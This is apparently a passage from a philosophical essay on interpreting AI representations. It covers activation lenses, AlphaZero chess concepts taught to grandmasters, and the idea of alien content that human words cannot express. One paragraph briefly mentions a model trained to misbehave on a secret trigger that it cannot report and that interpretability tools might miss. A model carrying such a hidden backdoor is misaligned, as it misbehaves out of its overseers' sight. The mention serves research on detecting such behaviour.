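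A state can also appear in the lens in one task but not in another. When the model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke its own lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered correctly, and numbers did appear. So a model may be able to report information when asked, even if it hasn't reported it before or no word for it has appeared in the lens.

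At any layer, the part of an activation that the lens can express in a few words makes up at most 10% of the variance. A description with an FVE of 0.7 could therefore in principle leave out all of it, and so miss exactly the contents that the model reasons with and reports. A verbalizer may also have the opposite fault and express only what the model it was copied from could have said. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. The model may be unable to say what the trigger is, although other methods can detect it, and the researchers don't know whether their autoencoder would find it.

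## Concepts for which there is no word

A verbalizer can describe an activation only in words that already exist. If a system sorts its inputs by a distinction that has no name, nobody can simply write down what the corresponding state is about. What an interpreter can do depends on whose vocabulary lacks the word.

Sometimes the interpreter has a word for a concept found in a system that has no language. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. As with the Othello network, the researchers supplied the words for these concepts.

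A system can also have a language but no word for a distinction it makes. A language model trained only on children's stories would probably learn to write "much water" but "many cups", and so to treat two kinds of noun differently. Linguists call them mass nouns and count nouns, but the stories contain neither term. A probe could find the distinction, but a verbalizer copied from this model could at best give examples of it. A model that had read a grammar book could name it. Many English speakers also follow the rule without knowing the terms.

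Even when nobody has a word for a concept, a phrase may express it. Before linguists had the term "mass noun", someone could have described these words as nouns that go with "much". Attributing content is hardest when no phrase expresses the concept either.

### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another player to help them with a task, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations. They could not train an ordinary probe, because labelling the positions would have required already knowing the concepts they were looking for.

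They used AlphaZero's preferences instead. Before it moves, the program compares many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and others it rated lower, and searched for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation for the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation for a rejected one. If v is (0, 2, 0) and the two activations are (5, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 4), the scores are 6 and 2, so the condition holds. The weights then pick out something the preferred continuation has more of. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

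To find advanced concepts, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results in two stages.

The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught. For each list of weights, the researchers collected other positions in which the same condition held. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

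The second stage tested whether a concept was new. The researchers tried to rebuild each list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first using positions from grandmasters' games and then using positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

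Neither filter is perfect. Students that learned from a concept's positions improved more than students that learned from random positions, even when tested on random positions. The chosen positions may therefore have taught good chess in general as well as a particular concept. The novelty test measures only what appears in human games, which may not include everything human players can think.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

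Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

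| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Across the 13 concepts, the total rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One concept involved unusual preparations for a sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. In another puzzle, the grandmaster missed a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where White's own king stood. The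 grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the second four.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it included only four players. They also acknowledge that the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong already do so. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the artificial students.

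It is also unclear how new the concepts are. The researchers say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and one grandmaster explained the queen move in ordinary chess terms, by the squares it protected and the pawn advance it prepared. If such an explanation captured everything the puzzles had in common, a phrase could express the concept even though no single word does. The researchers doubt that their own descriptions capture this much, and say that it may not be immediately clear what exactly the two puzzles share.

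### What the puzzles pass on

Dummett thought it excessive to demand that a theory give people concepts they lack. The chess study comes close to meeting this demand, because players who apparently lacked a concept became better at applying it. But they learned from example puzzles, not from a theory.

Dummett still wanted a theory to state what grasping a concept consists in. For the grandmaster, a theorist would have to say that he chooses a certain kind of plan when the position has a certain feature, but she has no word for the feature. The researchers' inequality does not supply one, because it describes AlphaZero's activations. A grandmaster has no such activations, so his grasp of the concept cannot consist in satisfying the inequality.

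We could describe the ability of the child who sorted square tiles without mentioning anyone else, but so far we can describe the grandmaster's ability only as finding the moves that AlphaZero would choose in positions of this group. So even if the ability is all there is to explain, this description explains his grasp of the concept by AlphaZero's and leaves AlphaZero's grasp unexplained.

Four examples are also compatible with many rules. The grandmaster might have learned to provoke weaknesses near the enemy king, or just to take seriously moves he would normally dismiss. McDowell's point about the child and the oblong tile applies, because a record of past moves does not determine what would count as misapplying the concept. Chess provides an independent standard for whether a move is good, but not for whether a player found it for the same reason as AlphaZero.

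So the examples pass on an ability, possibly the right one, without explaining the concept. Teaching may still help a theorist indirectly, because a player who has learned to recognise the feature can look for words to describe it.

### Alien content

AlphaZero's concepts are at least about chess, which its interpreters also play. In a speculative chapter of *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever consider AI systems with alien content, which human language cannot express.

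In their first example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court reports and other sources, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease or something that cuts across all our categories. We would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category, and we might learn the category from examples.

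A second system draws maps and is free to redesign its methods. It might abandon ordinary geometry, combine distances with dates and political relations, and use symbols that each depend for their meaning on all the others. Eventually, nobody might recognise what it draws as maps. An interpreter then wouldn't even know what kind of content to look for, so a set of examples would be much less useful.

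Cappelen and Dever add that a system producing ordinary English could still have alien content, because it could use our words to express something else. As tentative evidence from real models, they cite a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe neurons in the smaller model GPT-2 XL. One neuron received the label "truth, skin, or sun", and only a small fraction of the labels captured much of a neuron's behaviour. But if a neuron contributes to several familiar concepts at once, as it may, the odd label shows that the researchers chose the wrong vehicle of content, not that the model has an alien concept. Cappelen and Dever accept that the neurons do not establish alien content.

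They suggest two ways of communicating with such a system. The first, bridging, matches its content with something of ours that overlaps with it or plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, but a listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will be roughly right. If a system had no concept of harm, we could not give it a rule against harming people, but we could look for a concept of its own that was suitably connected with human flourishing. Schut and colleagues did something like this for chess when they mapped how AlphaZero's concepts relate to labelled ones. They found, for example, that the concept from the two puzzles was linked to White's gaining space.

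The second way, integration, is to acquire the content ourselves. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. If the word means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", anyone can use it, but we learn no more from it than from quoting a foreign word. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and the system's use only to determine which feature that is. People often borrow meanings from experts in this way. They may not be able to borrow them from a machine, because deferring to someone may require respecting them as someone who knows more about the subject.

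### Whether anyone could recognise such content

A follower of Davidson will object to the idea of alien content, because on Davidson's approach an interpreter finds out that a subject has beliefs by working out what they are. If she can interpret the subject, the content isn't alien, and if she can't express any of the subject's beliefs, she seems to have no reason to think that there is content at all, as opposed to complicated activity.

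Cappelen and Dever give two replies. The first is that an interpreter might recognise that a subject is sorting objects intelligently, yet have no category of her own that matches the sorting. The second is that the method might not apply, because it needs a subject with something like beliefs and desires, and an AI system might express content without having either. The second reply fits AlphaZero better than ChatGPT, since the rest of the book attributes both beliefs and desires to ChatGPT.

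The first reply is more persuasive if the interpreter can learn. "Content that she cannot express" could mean content she has no words for yet, or content she could never acquire words for. Davidson's objection is plausible for the second kind, but the first kind is familiar. A student who joins a laboratory can see that the others are sorting slides by some feature long before she can see the feature herself. Once she has learned to sort the slides, she can name the feature. Similarly, if AlphaZero has new concepts that grandmasters can learn, our inability to express them is temporary.

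Learning of this kind requires things that both sides can examine. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson (2025) draws on Davidson's argument to dispute the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's suggestion that a language model builds its own self-contained world. Denson proposes that a model's words are about the same world as ours. If so, its interpreters can inspect the things it groups together even when they don't yet see why.

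The incomprehensible maps are a harder case, because perhaps no one could learn to read them. But if a robot reliably reached its destinations with the right maps and got lost when someone altered them, the maps would represent the terrain according to a structural theory. An interpreter would then have grounds to say that they had some content, though she could not say what it was.

### How precisely examples fix a concept

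An interpreter can therefore show without words that a system treats certain cases alike, that one internal state causes this, and that changing the state changes what the system does. She can also teach the distinction to someone else and check whether the two of them agree on new cases. None of this presupposes that the system understands a language, so the circularity argument does not apply.

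But this evidence can distinguish two contents only if some available case fits one and not the other. Suppose everything the system marks as gloobish carries a certain parasite, and the parasite always produces a certain toxin. People who learn "gloobish" from examples could agree with the system every time, even if some have learned to detect the parasite and others the toxin. To tell which the system represents, they would need a case with one but not the other, and if no such case could occur, sorting would never distinguish the two contents. English speakers can distinguish them in thought because they have a word for each, with its own connections to other words.

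A modest theory cannot help with this. Its axiom for the new word would be:

"gloobish" is true of an object if and only if that object is gloobish.

Nobody can understand the last word of this axiom without first acquiring the concept. A reader who lacks the concept would learn as little from the axiom as from being told that "Moses" denotes Moses. The theorist could write instead that "gloobish" is true of whatever makes the red light flash. That would pick out the right objects, but it would describe them by their effect on the system's light, even though the system may be tracking a parasite. If she later learns to recognise the feature herself, she can state the axiom and understand it, but her theory will then take for granted a concept that she had to learn without the theory's help.
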